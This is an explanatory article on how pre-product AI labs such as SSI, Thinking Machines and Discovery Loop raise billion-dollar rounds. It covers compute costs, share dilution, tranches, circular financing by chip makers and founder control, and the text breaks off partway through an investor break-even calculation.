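# Billion-Dollar Rounds for AI Labs Without Products, Licence-and-Hire Deals, and What They Show About Frontier AI Finance

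## How start-ups are financed and what a frontier AI lab costs

Since 2024, two unusual kinds of deal have become common in AI finance. Investors have put very large sums into pre-product labs, which are AI research companies that do not yet have a product on sale. Large technology firms have also made licence-and-hire deals, licensing a start-up's technology and hiring its key people without buying the company.

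Jeff Dean, previously Google's chief scientist, founded Discovery Loop, a pre-product lab, with three colleagues in August 2026. On December 2, Dean (2026) announced in *Our Seed Round* that the company had raised $1.2 billion. It had 43 people and was sharing early results with a small group of companies. In an early licence-and-hire deal in March 2024, Microsoft hired almost the whole team of Inflection AI, the maker of a chatbot called Pi, and took a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated this as a merger in its decision, *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, even though Microsoft had not bought the company.

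### Rounds, shares and exits

A young company rarely earns enough to pay its bills. Many start-ups raise the difference from venture capital firms, which pool money from pension funds, universities and wealthy families and buy shares in companies too new for a bank loan. They invest in rounds, starting with a seed round that is traditionally a few million dollars. Series A, B, C and so on follow, often a year or two apart, and each is normally larger than the last because the company has more progress to show investors.

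Suppose a company has 80 million shares and agrees with investors on a price of $50 a share. The existing shares are then worth $4 billion on paper, which is the pre-money valuation. The company issues 20 million new shares to the investors for $1 billion. Its post-money valuation is $5 billion (the old value plus the new cash), and the investors own 20%, which is the amount raised divided by the post-money valuation. Dean gave only the amount raised, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Discovery Loop its investors now own.

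In this example, the founders and staff went from owning the whole company to owning 80% without selling any shares. This is called dilution, and it compounds. If the company sells another 20% in its next round, the founders and staff fall to 64% and the first investors to 16%. Dilution does no harm if the share price rises fast enough, since 16% of a $10 billion company is worth more than 20% of a $5 billion one. It does harm when a company needs a lot of money at a bad moment. Raising $1 billion at a post-money valuation of $2 billion, for example, means selling half the company. Radical Ventures, a venture firm that co-led Discovery Loop's round, lists this among the main risks of investing in "neolabs", the industry's word for research-led AI start-ups. A team may be unable to pay for its next cycle of computing without giving up more of the company than its owners can tolerate.

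A post-money valuation counts every share at the price of the newest ones, although the newest shares carry better rights and nobody has offered to buy the whole company at that price. Investors in start-ups usually buy preferred shares, while founders and employees hold common shares. Preferred shares carry extra rights. The most important one here is the liquidation preference, which means that when someone buys the company, or it closes, preferred shareholders get their money back before common shareholders get anything.

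In the usual form, a "1x non-participating" preference, investors choose between two payments. They can take back exactly what they put in, or they can convert their shares to common and take their percentage of the proceeds. If *I* is the investment, *f* the stake and *V* the sale price after debts, they receive whichever is larger, *f* × *V* or *I* (or all of *V*, if *V* is smaller than *I*). For the company above:

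| Sale price | Investors' choice | Investors receive | Founders and staff receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.6 billion | Money back | $0.6 billion | Nothing |
| $3 billion | Money back | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| $5 billion | Either | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $10 billion | Convert to common | $2 billion | $8 billion |

If the sale price falls from $5 billion towards $1 billion, common shareholders absorb the entire reduction. The size of the round therefore matters to employees in a way that the headline valuation doesn't show. After a billion-dollar round, investors are due $1 billion before employees receive anything, compared with a few million dollars after an ordinary seed round. This preference applies only to events listed in the company's charter, normally a merger, a sale of substantially all the assets or a winding-up.

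Employees earn their shares by staying at the company, a process called vesting. On a common four-year schedule, nothing vests until the end of the first year, when a quarter of the grant does, and the rest vests in equal monthly amounts. Someone who leaves after 18 months keeps 18/48 of the grant, or 37.5%. Investors usually want founders on a similar schedule, because early on they are paying largely for the founders' future work. Some contracts speed up vesting if another company buys the employer.

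Shareholders mostly get cash when the company is sold or lists on a stock exchange. Many start-ups run out of money before either happens. Preferred shares normally convert to common shares at a listing and lose their preference. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish their accounts to list in Hong Kong in January 2026. Those accounts, together with press reports about OpenAI and Anthropic, are among the best public evidence of what an AI lab costs to run.

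### Where the money goes

A frontier AI lab's biggest expense is compute, the processing power used to train and run its models. Compute made up 57% to 70% of total spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to a breakdown by the research institute Epoch AI, reproduced in Awesome Capital (2026). Anthropic spent an estimated $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute.

The remaining 30% to 43% covers researchers' pay, offices, marketing and everything else. Epoch AI could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs, so a precise figure for pay at a leading US lab is missing. The totals include pay in shares, which uses no cash, so compute would take up an even larger part of cash spending.

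Labs use compute to run experiments that test which ideas work, to carry out the long final training run that produces the model they release, and to answer users' queries once the model is out, which engineers call inference. Public discussion of "the cost of training a model" usually means the final run, which is a modest part of the bill. According to AIgazine, reporting Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024: $2 billion on inference and $5 billion on research and development. Of that $5 billion, about $400 million went on the final run of GPT-4.5 and about $80 million on the final runs of other models. Nearly all the rest went on basic research, experiments and models that OpenAI never released.

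Because one company in one year may not be representative, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the comparison for MiniMax and Z.ai, the two companies listed in Hong Kong. They compared each company's declared spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models it released about a quarter later. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, against 9.6% at OpenAI. The error bars are wide, and a single video model with a poorly known training cost makes up about 40% of MiniMax's total. Still, final runs were a minority of research compute spending at all three companies, even though that spending ranged from $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai to $5 billion at OpenAI.

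Final runs have themselves become much more expensive. Epoch AI estimated the cost of training 45 models, each among the ten largest of its day by training compute, and found that it grew 2.4 times a year. The estimate counts energy and the wear on the chips. Pricing the same runs at cloud rental rates gives figures about twice as high on average, which probably overstates the cost to a giant with its own data centres but comes closer to what a start-up would pay. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* follows Epoch AI's database to July 2026, by which time the most expensive run had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. Over a little more than three years, that is about a doubling each year. At 2.4 times a year the increase would have been about eighteenfold, so growth at the very top seems to have slowed somewhat. It has also been uneven, as Epoch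 AI notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 before it.

Total compute bills have grown faster than that. In Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rises from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, or about fourfold a year. Part of this spending goes to serving customers. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that chip rents rose during 2026 while the prices that AI companies charge their users fell. A pre-product lab avoids this squeeze for a while because it has few users to serve, and it can put nearly all its compute into research.

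### What $1 billion rents

Most start-ups rent chips by the hour. The standard unit of comparison is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip released in 2022. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys the chip rental market, puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, $1 billion buys about 426 million chip-hours, enough to run 48,600 H100s day and night for a year.

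Denain and Wu's formula for the cost of a training run, turned around, converts this into computing work:

operations = (dollars ÷ price per chip-hour) × 3,600 seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

An H100 can in principle do 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, and Denain and Wu assume that training achieves 15% to 35% of that rate. With those values, $1 billion pays for roughly 2 to 5 × 10^26 operations, if the lab spends it all on a single training run.

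How much computing power $1 billion buys depends on rental prices. In October 2025 the same contract cost $1.70 an hour, and $1 billion would have rented 67,000 H100s for a year. A lab that waited five months could rent over a quarter less computing power for the same money. Prices for newer chips have kept rising since. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report from early December, gives two index prices for Nvidia's B200, $6.62 an hour from SemiAnalysis and $8.92 from Ornn, another price tracker. At those prices, $1 billion rents between 13,000 and 17,000 B200s for a year. Each does a little over twice the work of an H100, so together they equal about 29,000 to 39,000 H100s. These are short-term prices, and a lab that signs for several years should pay less, so $1 billion bought roughly 30,000 to 50,000 H100-equivalents for a year in 2026.

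For the same money, a lab that buys chips instead of renting them gets fewer but can use them for longer. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion. At that rate, $1 billion builds about 26 megawatts of capacity, enough for around 12,600 of Nvidia's GB300 chips by SemiAnalysis's conversion.

This is an enormous amount of equipment for almost any other start-up, but very little for the leading AI labs. Anthropic's bill for the third quarter of 2026 works out at $1 billion every nine days. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, or about $1 billion a week.

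A lab cannot spend the whole round on chips, either. Radical Ventures says that compute typically takes "well over half" of a neolab's spending. If the share is 60%, $1 billion leaves $600 million for compute. If the lab divided its research compute as OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai did, its final training runs would get between $58 million and $136 million. GPT-4.5's final run cost about $400 million. A lab that wanted a run of that size, and kept the same ratio of experiments to final training, would need $1.8 billion to $4.2 billion for research compute alone. Three companies are a thin basis for a ratio, and a lab with a more efficient method could do better. But on present evidence, a billion-dollar round pays for a serious programme of experiments and a mid-sized model or two, not a conventional attempt at the frontier.

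### Why the usual order breaks

Venture investors ordinarily fund a company in stages, as it proves itself. The first few million dollars pay for a first version of the product. If customers want it, the next investors can base their price on sales figures, and their larger sum goes into selling more of a product that already works. Most mistakes come to light early, before investors have put much money into them.

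A frontier lab has to spend heavily before its first sale, because its experiments are its product development and need thousands of chips before anyone knows whether the idea works. Labs with cash in hand also have an advantage in renting those chips. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* gives 25% as the typical prepayment on longer contracts, so a lab that signs a $400 million rental contract would have to pay $100 million before it runs a single job. Even labs that could prepay were not guaranteed chips in the spring of 2026, when SemiAnalysis reported that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. SemiAnalysis arranges some of these rentals, so it has some interest in describing a tight market, though its price data also point to one. A lab that raised $5 million, showed some progress and then raised more might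 have found no chips to rent.

Early rounds have grown accordingly. In *$100 million-plus funding rounds used to be incredibly rare*, Garfinkle (2026) reported in January that rounds above $100 million had come to make up about 40% of seed and Series A funding.

MiniMax and Z.ai are the best counterexamples to the idea that a lab needs so much money so soon, since each built and sold models on less than $220 million of research compute a year. Denain and Wu suggest that a company behind the frontier might skip many failed experiments by reading what the leaders publish, training on the output of their models, or simply knowing that something is possible. They found only weak support for this in the spending data. MiniMax devotes a larger share of its research compute to final runs than OpenAI does, as one would expect of a company that needs fewer experiments, but Z.ai looks much like OpenAI.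 Even if the shortcut works, it is of limited use to a lab whose whole pitch is a method that nobody has tried at scale, because that lab has no leader to copy. It has to pay for its own failures, and its investors have to value it before it has any sales, and often before it has any results.

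## AI labs without products and what their first rounds consist of

A pre-product lab is a company that mainly researches AI models and that sold at least $100 million of shares before the public could buy or use anything it had made. The $100 million floor is a convention that excludes ordinary seed rounds. The label describes a company on the day of a funding round, and at least two well-known labs that fit it then have since released products.

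### Hard cases

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) best fits the definition. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024. In a joint announcement with the lab, Nvidia (2026) described it as having "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Most labs without a product hope to have one fairly soon, but SSI says it plans to go straight to a system that can do everything people can and does not threaten them. Its investors therefore accepted that they would go years without sales figures.

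Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, before it had released anything. That October the lab launched Tinker, which lets researchers adapt existing models to their own purposes. Its first model, Inkling, followed in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Thinking Machines Inkling* that the lab admitted other models were better and pitched Inkling at firms that want to customise a model.

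People disagree about when Thinking Machines stopped being a pre-product lab. GeekWire's *Etzioni on AI the virgin unicorns*, a survey of highly valued labs with nothing to sell, treats Tinker as a limited research release, not a commercial product. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines' sales had passed an annual rate of $100 million by September 2026. The figure comes from one unnamed person who knows the lab's finances. If it is roughly right, Thinking Machines has a product in any ordinary sense, and investors buying its shares now can see evidence of sales that the 2025 investors could not.

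The pattern is older than SSI. Mistral, a French lab, raised €105 million in June 2023, about four weeks after it was founded and three months before it released a model. That round is just above the minimum size counted here. Inflection raised $1.3 billion the same month, but it had released its chatbot, Pi, in May. Pi was free and earned almost nothing, but investors could see whether people used it, so this round falls outside the definition. The $225 million that Inflection raised in 2022 does qualify, because it came before Pi's release.

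OpenAI had no product when it launched in 2015 and announced $1 billion in funding. This doesn't count as a billion-dollar round because OpenAI was then a non-profit, and its backers were donors who received no shares. The donors had also only pledged the money, and OpenAI later said it received about $130 million.

Some other start-ups raise similar sums with no revenue. Unconventional AI, which is designing a new kind of energy-efficient computer, was two months old when it raised $475 million at a $4.5 billion valuation, according to PYMNTS's *Unconventional AI Leads Funding Flurry With $475 Million Seed Round*. It is not a pre-product lab because it builds hardware rather than models, but its investors have much the same problem of pricing an untested idea.

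Drug start-ups are the closest comparison, because they also spend investors' money on research for years before they can sell anything. *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), an analysis of neolabs published in Chinese by the venture firm Leonis Capital, contrasts AI labs with drug companies, which move through laboratory work, three phases of clinical trials and regulatory approval. Each stage has a defined test, and investors can set a new price when the result comes in. An AI lab has no equivalent tests. It chooses which results to publish and when, and SSI has published none, so outsiders may learn very little between rounds about whether a lab's idea works.

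### How many there are

Most counts cover neolabs, a wider group that includes labs with products. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 neolabs, which raised about $40 billion over three years. The firm has a commercial reason to present the category as large and important. It co-led Discovery Loop's round and has invested in Periodic Labs, World Labs and Ricursive Intelligence, and its essay ends by inviting neolab founders to get in touch.

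Other counts differ widely, though not in the direction this interest would suggest. Leonis Capital found 119 neolabs and $94.3 billion since 2024, more than double Radical's total. Rojas cites a much narrower count of 29 labs founded since June 2024, which had raised $23 billion from venture investors. The average per lab is about $1 billion in Radical's count and $0.79 billion in the other two. These averages are roughly similar, but the counts differ in which companies they include. Leonis includes robotics and AI for science, for example, and by Radical's figures only $15 billion went to neolabs that pursue general intelligence.

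Rojas also reports that fewer than 35% of neolabs have anything to sell. If that holds for Radical's 40, about 26 or more have nothing to sell. No public list applies the stricter definition above to every lab, so the number of pre-product labs is a rough estimate.

### Nine labs in December 2026

At least two of the nine best-known labs, Thinking Machines and Periodic Labs, now have paying customers. Periodic Labs pairs AI models with robotic laboratories that make and test new materials. Maini (2026), in *Periodic Labs*, writes that by March 2026, about six months after its first round, the company had reportedly signed up semiconductor companies and was earning revenue. According to press reports that month, it was in talks to raise $500 million at a $7 billion valuation, but nobody had confirmed the round by June.

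SSI is the hardest to assess. In late August 2026, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) quoted an SSI investor who said a first model would arrive within days. The article also reported second-hand praise for the model from unnamed people. Two months later, Rojas wrote that SSI had still released no research or product.

AMI Labs, co-founded by former Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun, works on "world models", which learn from video and other sensor data to predict what will happen in a physical setting. In March 2026 the company was doing fundamental research and planned to eventually offer its models to factories and hospitals, according to Sacra's *AMI Labs*. *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (IT桔子, 2026), a Chinese start-up database's survey of fast-rising AI companies, still listed it in September as doing only research in its first year.

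David Silver, who led work on game-playing AI at Google DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn by trial and error in simulated worlds, without human data. *没有产品、没有营收，这家AI公司如何做到51亿美元估值？* (2026), 虎嗅网's Chinese edition of a Forbes investigation, reports that Silver had no near-term plans for a product as of July 2026. Humans&, whose founders want AI to help people work together, had no product, according to GeekWire's survey. Reflection AI had not yet released a frontier model when it raised $2 billion in October 2025, and planned to release an openly downloadable one in 2026.

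Mirendil and Discovery Loop both want AI agents to do much of the work of AI research. *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (Rojas, 2026) describes a result Mirendil has published, in which one of its researchers, working with agents, trained a model from scratch in three and a half months for less than $10 million, including experiments. That is strikingly little compared with the cost of frontier labs' final training runs, but it is one model, and Mirendil has disclosed no revenue. Discovery Loop has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which agents try to improve its models and infrastructure. Dean says its staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere "based on various metrics", but does not name them.

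The table gives the main rounds. Valuations are post-money unless marked, and a dash means that the sources named give no figure.

| Lab | Date | Raised | Valuation | Staff | Research bet | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI | Sep 2024 | $1bn | About $5bn | 10 | Safe superintelligence, method secret | IT之家 |
| SSI | Apr 2025 | $2bn | $32bn | – | Same | IT之家 |
| SSI | Jul 2026 | Undisclosed; about $5bn reported | $32bn reported | Over 50 | Same | Globes, Rojas |
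| Thinking Machines | Jul 2025 | $2bn | $12bn | About 30 at launch | Models that users can customise | Rojas; press reports for staff |
| Periodic Labs | Sep 2025 | $300m | $1.3bn | 64 a year later | Learning from physical experiments | Maini |
| Reflection | Oct 2025 | $2bn | $8bn | About 60 | Reinforcement learning, open models | Press reports |
| Humans& | Jan 2026 | $480m | $4.48bn | About 20 | AI for human collaboration | GeekWire; press reports for date and staff |
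| AMI Labs | Mar 2026 | $1.03bn | About $4.5bn | About 10 | World models | Sacra |
| Ineffable | Apr 2026 | $1.1bn | $5.1bn | – | Learning without human data | AgentScout |
| Mirendil | Jun 2026 | $200m | About $1bn | 20 | Agents that do AI research | Rojas |
| Mirendil | Nov 2026 | $1bn | Undisclosed; $5bn in earlier talks | – | Same | Rojas |
| Discovery Loop | Dec 2026 | $1.2bn | Undisclosed; about $10bn in earlier talks | 43 | Automated improvement loops | Dean, Leonis Capital |

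The information on SSI's first two rounds comes from IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, and the date of Ineffable's round comes from AgentScout's *Weekly Funding Roundup* (2026). Sources disagree on how much SSI has raised in total. Globes reports $7 billion, while Rojas gives $8 billion, which matches the sum of SSI's three rounds in the table.

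Other sources only appear to disagree. GeekWire gives AMI Labs' pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion, while Sacra's figure of $4.5 billion includes the new money. The same distinction matters in reports about Thinking Machines. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) describes talks in September about a round of $5 billion to $6 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion, which would value the lab at $45 billion or more after the round. By November the lab was still preparing a round of about $5 billion, according to *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко).

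Many outlets had first reported those September talks as a $1 billion round. The Information, which broke the story, later raised the figure, but most of the coverage kept the old one. The details had come from Andreessen Horowitz, an existing investor, which was briefing its own investors. Figures for rounds still under negotiation often come from existing shareholders, who gain if others believe the price is rising.

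### What arrives when a lab "raises $1 billion"

None of the nine labs has published its investment contracts. Outsiders usually know the total, some of the investors and perhaps a valuation. The total can exceed the cash the lab receives, as the Financial Times' Lex column pointed out in September 2026. Some of it may depend on future events, and some may take a form other than cash.

Investors can pay in tranches, either on set dates or when the lab reaches a milestone, such as training a model that performs well enough on an agreed test. This restores some of the staged funding that venture investors normally rely on, but a lab can still announce a sum it may never collect in full. A strategic investor such as a cloud provider can contribute compute credits instead of cash, which the lab can use only on that provider's machines. A chip maker can offer an allocation, a promise to sell the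 lab a certain number of chips. An allocation is valuable in a shortage, but the lab still has to pay for the chips.

Suppose the company from the previous section, with 80 million shares at $50 each, announces a $1 billion round at a post-money valuation of $5 billion. Investors pay $500 million in cash immediately and promise another $300 million if the lab reaches a milestone. A cloud provider contributes the remaining $200 million in credits, valued at its list price. On the first day, the lab can spend $500 million freely, half the announced amount.

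The credits are worth less than their face value if the lab could have rented the same chips more cheaply elsewhere. If other providers charge 25% less, the credits save the lab $150 million. In that case, a lab that misses its milestone would have received $650 million of value from a $1 billion round.

The $5 billion valuation also includes $300 million that the company has not received. If the company issues shares only as investors pay for them, the cash and credits buy 14 million shares. The company then has 94 million shares, worth $4.7 billion at $50 each, and the new investors own 14.9% instead of 20%.

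Supplying credits may cost the provider much less than their list price, particularly if it has idle machines, so it can accept a higher share price than an investor who pays cash. 虎嗅网 reports that large technology companies are less sensitive to price than venture firms because their investments often come with chip supply or cloud contracts. They can therefore earn money from the lab even if its shares do badly.

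It is hard to establish how often pre-product labs raise money this way. Radical Ventures calls cloud commitments, chip allocation agreements and financing from specialised chip-rental companies standard features of investment in AI model companies. The firm sees many contracts, so its judgement is informed, but it gives no numbers. The clearest public example of staged payment involves OpenAI, which already has products to sell. In 2025 Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Headlines reported the $100 billion, but that was the most Nvidia intended to invest, and payment depended on data centres that nobody had yet built.

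### One company at two prices

In reports about AI start-ups, "tranches" can also mean two groups of shares that a company sells within weeks of each other at very different prices. Ineffable Intelligence sold shares this way, according to company filings that 虎嗅网 describes. Sequoia and others first invested $11 million at a pre-money valuation of about $55 million. Roughly a month later, investors including Lightspeed, Index Ventures, DST Global and Sequoia put in $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion. Only the final valuation of $5.1 billion appeared in headlines.

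According to the article, the price differed by a factor of more than 70, which is the ratio of the two pre-money valuations. The price per share probably rose a little less. The first sale left the company worth $66 million, its $55 million pre-money valuation plus the $11 million raised, and investors then valued those same shares at $4 billion. If the company issued no other shares in between, the price per share rose by a factor of about 61.

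With the same assumption, it is possible to work out what each group received:

- The early investors bought 11/66 of the company, or 16.7%. The later sale diluted them to 13.1%, worth $667 million on paper.
- The later investors paid $1.1 billion for 21.6%.
- Together the two groups paid $1.111 billion for 34.6%, an average post-money valuation of about $3.2 billion.

An investor who took part in both sales paid a blend of the two prices. A person familiar with the deal told Forbes that Sequoia had invested most of its money at the higher price, but even a small investment at the lower price could greatly reduce the average. Suppose a firm invested $5 million in the first sale and $200 million in the second. About 98% of its money would have gone in at the higher price, yet it would own 9.9% of the company for $205 million. That implies an effective valuation of about $2.1 billion, well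 under half of the headline valuation.

A later investor who sees a famous firm's name beside "$5.1 billion" may not know that the firm bought in at a lower price. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the AI company Mercor, called the practice a Sequoia scam and said that founders use the high figure to mislead employees and later investors. Shaun Maguire, a Sequoia partner, replied that this was unfair, because the later investors had offered the high price and the early investors would never have paid it. Both can be right. Maguire's defence is reasonable for later investors, who are professionals and can ask to see earlier share sales, but it is weaker for employees, who have little bargaining power and often see only the headline figure.

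Employees usually receive options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price. According to 虎嗅网, people who join after the announcement get a price closer to the headline valuation than to the average that investors paid. If someone bought Ineffable for $5.1 billion, the early investors would have made about 61 times their money, while an employee whose options were priced at the headline valuation would make nothing.

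AI companies other than labs also raise rounds in tranches. The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy* describes a $300 million round in three tranches for Gimlet Labs, which works on running AI models efficiently. The final valuation was about $3 billion. Young AI companies' valuations can also rise quickly without tranches. Flapping Airplanes, a lab with a couple of dozen people and no product, was valued at $1.5 billion in January 2026 and $6 billion in October.

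### Nvidia, Alphabet and the returning dollar

Nvidia has invested in at least seven of the nine labs in the table: SSI, Thinking Machines, Periodic Labs, Reflection, Humans&, AMI Labs and Mirendil. Radical Ventures ranks it as the most active strategic investor in AI model companies, ahead of every venture firm. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has invested in SSI, Mirendil and Discovery Loop, and its venture arm, GV, has invested in Humans&. Both companies sell the labs' biggest input, computing power. Nvidia makes the chips that most of the labs use, and Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and rents them through its cloud business.

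Some of the money Nvidia invests in a lab comes back to Nvidia. Suppose Nvidia pays $1 for new shares and the lab spends 60 cents of it on renting compute. The cloud provider spends perhaps half of that, or 30 cents, on Nvidia equipment, because it also has to pay for buildings, electricity and other costs. Nvidia records the 30 cents as revenue. If its gross margin is 70%, close to what it has reported in recent years, 21 cents of that is profit before overheads. Nvidia has therefore paid a net 79 cents for $1 of shares.

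In general, the net cost to Nvidia of each dollar of shares is:

net cost = 1 − (share spent on compute × part of that reaching Nvidia × gross margin)

If a lab spent the whole dollar directly on Nvidia's chips, the net cost would fall to 30 cents. Journalists call this circular financing. The lab announces the dollar as an investment and the chip maker later records it as a sale, so anyone who adds the two together will overestimate how much outside money has entered the industry.

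SSI's deal with Nvidia comes close to the direct version. Globes puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion, which neither company has confirmed, and says SSI will probably return the money by buying processors. SSI said the investment would let it increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $5 billion would pay for about 130 megawatts of data centre.

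The lab's purchases can also exceed the investment. With the usual 25% prepayment, a dollar from Nvidia can secure a rental contract worth $4. The cloud provider then has to buy or borrow chips for the full amount. In March 2026 Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines, and the two agreed to deploy at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems from early 2027. If Nvidia supplies $2.5 billion to $3 billion of the new round, as Dina reports, and the lab uses all of it as prepayment, it could sign contracts for $10 billion to $12 billion. That is less than a third of the cost of building a gigawatt. Others, probably cloud providers and their lenders, will have to finance most of that cost and trust that the lab can pay rent for years.

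Whether circular financing distorts anything depends on what the chip maker would have done without it. The calculation above treats Nvidia's profit on the chips as a result of its investment, which makes sense only if Nvidia would not have sold those chips anyway. During the chip shortage of spring 2026, it could probably have sold them to another buyer at a similar price. If so, the investment adds little to Nvidia's total sales, and each dollar of shares it buys costs it a full dollar.

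Nvidia also gains influence over where its chips go and what labs build on them. Before July 2026, SSI relied mainly on Google's TPUs. Google had agreed to supply them on a large scale, and Alphabet had invested in SSI's 2025 round. After Nvidia invested, Sutskever called the chipmaker's new Vera Rubin systems the lab's "big bet". SSI will also help Nvidia develop future hardware, and Thinking Machines has agreed to design training systems for Nvidia's chips. An investor that wants to keep researchers from getting used to a rival's hardware can reasonably pay more for a lab's shares than they are worth on their own.

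Nvidia's investments in labs that buy its chips become more dangerous if chips become plentiful, because Nvidia would need these customers more and they would depend on its money to keep buying. If several labs failed at once, Nvidia would lose both the value of its stakes in them and part of its sales. Something similar happened to makers of telephone equipment around 2000, when customers they had lent money to went bankrupt. Equity has one advantage over those loans, because a lab does not have to repay it on a fixed date. Pre-product labs also remain small customers for Nvidia. Anthropic alone spent nearly twice as much on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 as Nvidia reportedly invested in SSI.

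Strategic investors can also compete with the labs they own shares in. Sacra notes that Nvidia offers its own world models, called Cosmos, to the robotics companies that AMI Labs hopes to serve. Nvidia does well if many such labs buy its chips, and has no particular reason to want AMI to beat the others. Google is similarly Mirendil's investor, its cloud supplier and a rival in AI research. A strategic investor's willingness to pay is therefore weak evidence of what a lab would be worth to an investor with nothing to sell it.

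### Who controls the lab

A company's board can normally dismiss its chief executive, approve new share sales and agree to sell the business. Founders tend to lose their board majority over several rounds, as each large investor asks for a seat. A typical board might have two founders, two investors and one independent director, each with one vote, so the founders need at least one other director's vote for a majority.

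Murati reportedly negotiated much stronger terms at Thinking Machines. According to Future Nexus, Murati's vote on the board equals all the other directors' votes combined, plus one. This gives Murati a majority on a board of any size, so the other directors cannot remove Murati on their own. Robin Wigglesworth, a Financial Times journalist, found it alarming that investors would hand over $2 billion with no disclosed product, finances or strategy and also accept "zero control".

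That description is a little overstated, because investors with preferred shares usually keep a veto over certain decisions, such as issuing new shares that would be repaid before theirs. They also keep their liquidation preference, and directors still owe legal duties to the company however many votes they have. Thinking Machines has not published its terms, so outsiders can't tell which of these protections its investors have. The investors seem to have given up the power to replace the company's leader, which is the usual remedy when a company struggles.

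A founder can also keep control by selling very little of the company. Lin Junyang, who led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, registered a company called 语用科技 in Shanghai in May 2026. Three months later investors valued it at about $2 billion, though it had no product. Two venture firms invested $100 million each and Tencent invested $20 million. If the $2 billion is post-money, those three own 11%. IT桔子 reports that Lin controls about 88% through a direct holding and two related entities, so Lin needs no special voting rights. A lab that wants $1 billion at a similar valuation would have to sell half its shares, and extra votes would then help its founder keep control.

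Discovery Loop protects its aims differently, as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. Under the law of Delaware, where most US start-ups incorporate, directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests against that benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives them firmer legal ground than directors of an ordinary company have for turning down a lucrative sale for the sake of the mission.

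Public benefit corporation status gives the public very little power. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit, and in a private company those suing must together hold at least 2% of the shares. The company must report on its public benefit every two years, but only to shareholders. Directors may give the benefit modest weight and still comply. If one founder controls the board, the status gives that founder more discretion but does little to ensure that the founder uses it well.

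Investors also differ in how much they know about the labs. One investor who heard Silver's pitch for Ineffable told Forbes that it was a half-hour video call with no slides or written memo, and that investor's firm declined to invest. Nvidia invested in SSI after what the companies called rare access to SSI's closely guarded research. A supplier with chips to offer can apparently ask for access that some ordinary investors don't get.

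Even investors with no votes have some influence, because these labs spend quickly and have no sales. A lab that raises $1 billion and spends $500 million a year must persuade somebody to invest again within two years. Globes reports that some of SSI's backers were already pressing Sutskever in August 2026 to show progress towards a product. Researchers can also apply pressure by leaving, which Murati's extra votes at Thinking Machines could not prevent. According to Стаценко, a third of the lab's team had gone by November 2026, some of them to Meta.

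## Why investors pay billions before there is a product

Investors in a pre-product lab cannot value its sales, so they value what it might become. Radical Ventures calls this "the ultimate power law": most neolabs will never reach the frontier, but one that does could pay for an investor's whole portfolio. The case for investing rests on four premises:

- A new team can still reach the frontier, as Anthropic did.
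- A few researchers are the scarce input, so a lab that has them has most of what it needs.
- Those researchers will stay together long enough to finish the work.
- If the bet fails, a large firm will pay for the team.

If another company is willing to buy the team, that limits how much investors can lose. The other premises concern the chance of a very large success, and even a small chance can justify the price.

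### The odds investors need

As an example with invented figures, suppose investors pay $1 billion for 20% of a lab.

| Outcome | Chance | Investors receive | Chance × amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lab becomes a $400 billion company | 3% | $32 billion | $0.96 billion |
| A large firm makes a deal that returns the investment once | 40% | $1 billion | $0.40 billion |
| The lab fails and investors recover 20% | 57% | $0.2 billion | $0.11 billion |
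| Expected return | | | $1.47 billion |

The investors receive $32 billion in the best case because later rounds have diluted them to 8%. Four more rounds that each sell a fifth of the company would dilute them by roughly that much. About two-thirds of the expected return comes from an outcome with a 3% chance.

If *p* is the chance of the large success and the chance of a rescue deal stays at 40%, investors break even when:

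32*p* + 0.4 × 1 + (0.6 − *p*) × 0.2 = 1

The answer is about 1.5%. If no large firm would pay for the team, the rescue deals become ordinary failures:

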